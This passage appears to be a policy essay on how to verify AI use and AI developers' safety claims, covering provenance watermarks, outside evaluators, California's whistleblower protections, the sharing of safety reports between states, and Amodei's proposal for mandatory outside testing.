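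Supervised work gives much stronger evidence. Close monitoring eliminated copying in the German exams, and a supervisor can keep phones and laptops out of the room. Supervision is practical for a two-hour exam but not for writing a novel. It also costs money and can exclude people who live far away, care for children or need to work at their own pace. Remote monitoring avoids the travel but puts a camera in people's homes, and software that detects suspicious movements can flag people who did nothing wrong.

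Provenance records attach information about a file's origin to the file itself. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's main tools, the shared industry standard C2PA and the invisible watermark SynthID, as ways to help people understand how content was made and edited. These marks don't depend on the honesty of the person who benefits from hiding AI use, because the tool adds them automatically. But a missing mark isn't evidence of human work. The person may have used a tool that adds no marks, or paraphrased the text until the watermark disappeared. Detailed records can also expose who made something and when, which could endanger an anonymous source.

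For AI developers, outside evaluators are the closest substitute for a tax authority's second record. Evaluators need access to models and internal results, so developers worry about leaks, and each evaluation takes staff time. Legislators have tried to spare smaller companies. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers above the revenue threshold, and the EU's 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system for high-risk AI. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, a problem California's legislators acknowledged and left for future legislation.

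Outsiders may not even have the facts needed to tell whether a developer meets the law's threshold, such as how much computing power it used. In its annual review of the law's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

Employees often know things that an evaluator would take months to find. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter criticising AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The California State Assembly cited the letter in its analysis of an earlier safety bill. California's 2025 law forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports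 through it.

If an employee shows in court that reporting probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is a strong protection, but the main provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors during drafting, and an engineer on another team who sees falsified results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Luskin (2025) credits the law with recognising the need for secure reporting channels, but argues that its protections are inadequate.

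Whistleblowers can be wrong or hold a grudge, so their reports should prompt an investigation, not decide its outcome. California requires them to have only "reasonable cause to believe" there is a problem. That standard is sensible for protecting whistleblowers but far too low for fining a company.

States could also compare what developers tell them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests exchanging confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already share. A developer that described the same incident differently to two states would then risk being caught. But both reports would still come from the developer, so comparing them would not reveal a lie told consistently to both states.

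### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes replacing much of this self-reporting with outside checks. The law would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

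Of these measures, resident evaluators would probably do most to make a false statement risky. An annual auditor mostly sees the records the developer has kept, while someone who works there every day could notice tests missing from them. Resident evaluators could also grow too close to the developer, so it would matter who employed them and whether they could report directly to the government. The power to block training is a much heavier sanction than a $1 million fine, and it could take effect before any harm occurred. But to use it fairly, a government would need good evidence, which is hard to get without an agreed safety test.

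David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that a leading company will help write rules that it can afford to follow and its rivals can't. This deserves to be taken seriously because Amodei runs such a company. A revenue threshold would protect the smallest developers, but a mid-sized challenger just above it would pay a much larger share of its income for evaluators than Anthropic would. Publicly funded testing or fees that rise with revenue would reduce that disadvantage. The government would also have to keep leading developers from deciding what counts as an adequate test, which will be difficult while they employ so many of the people who know how to design one.
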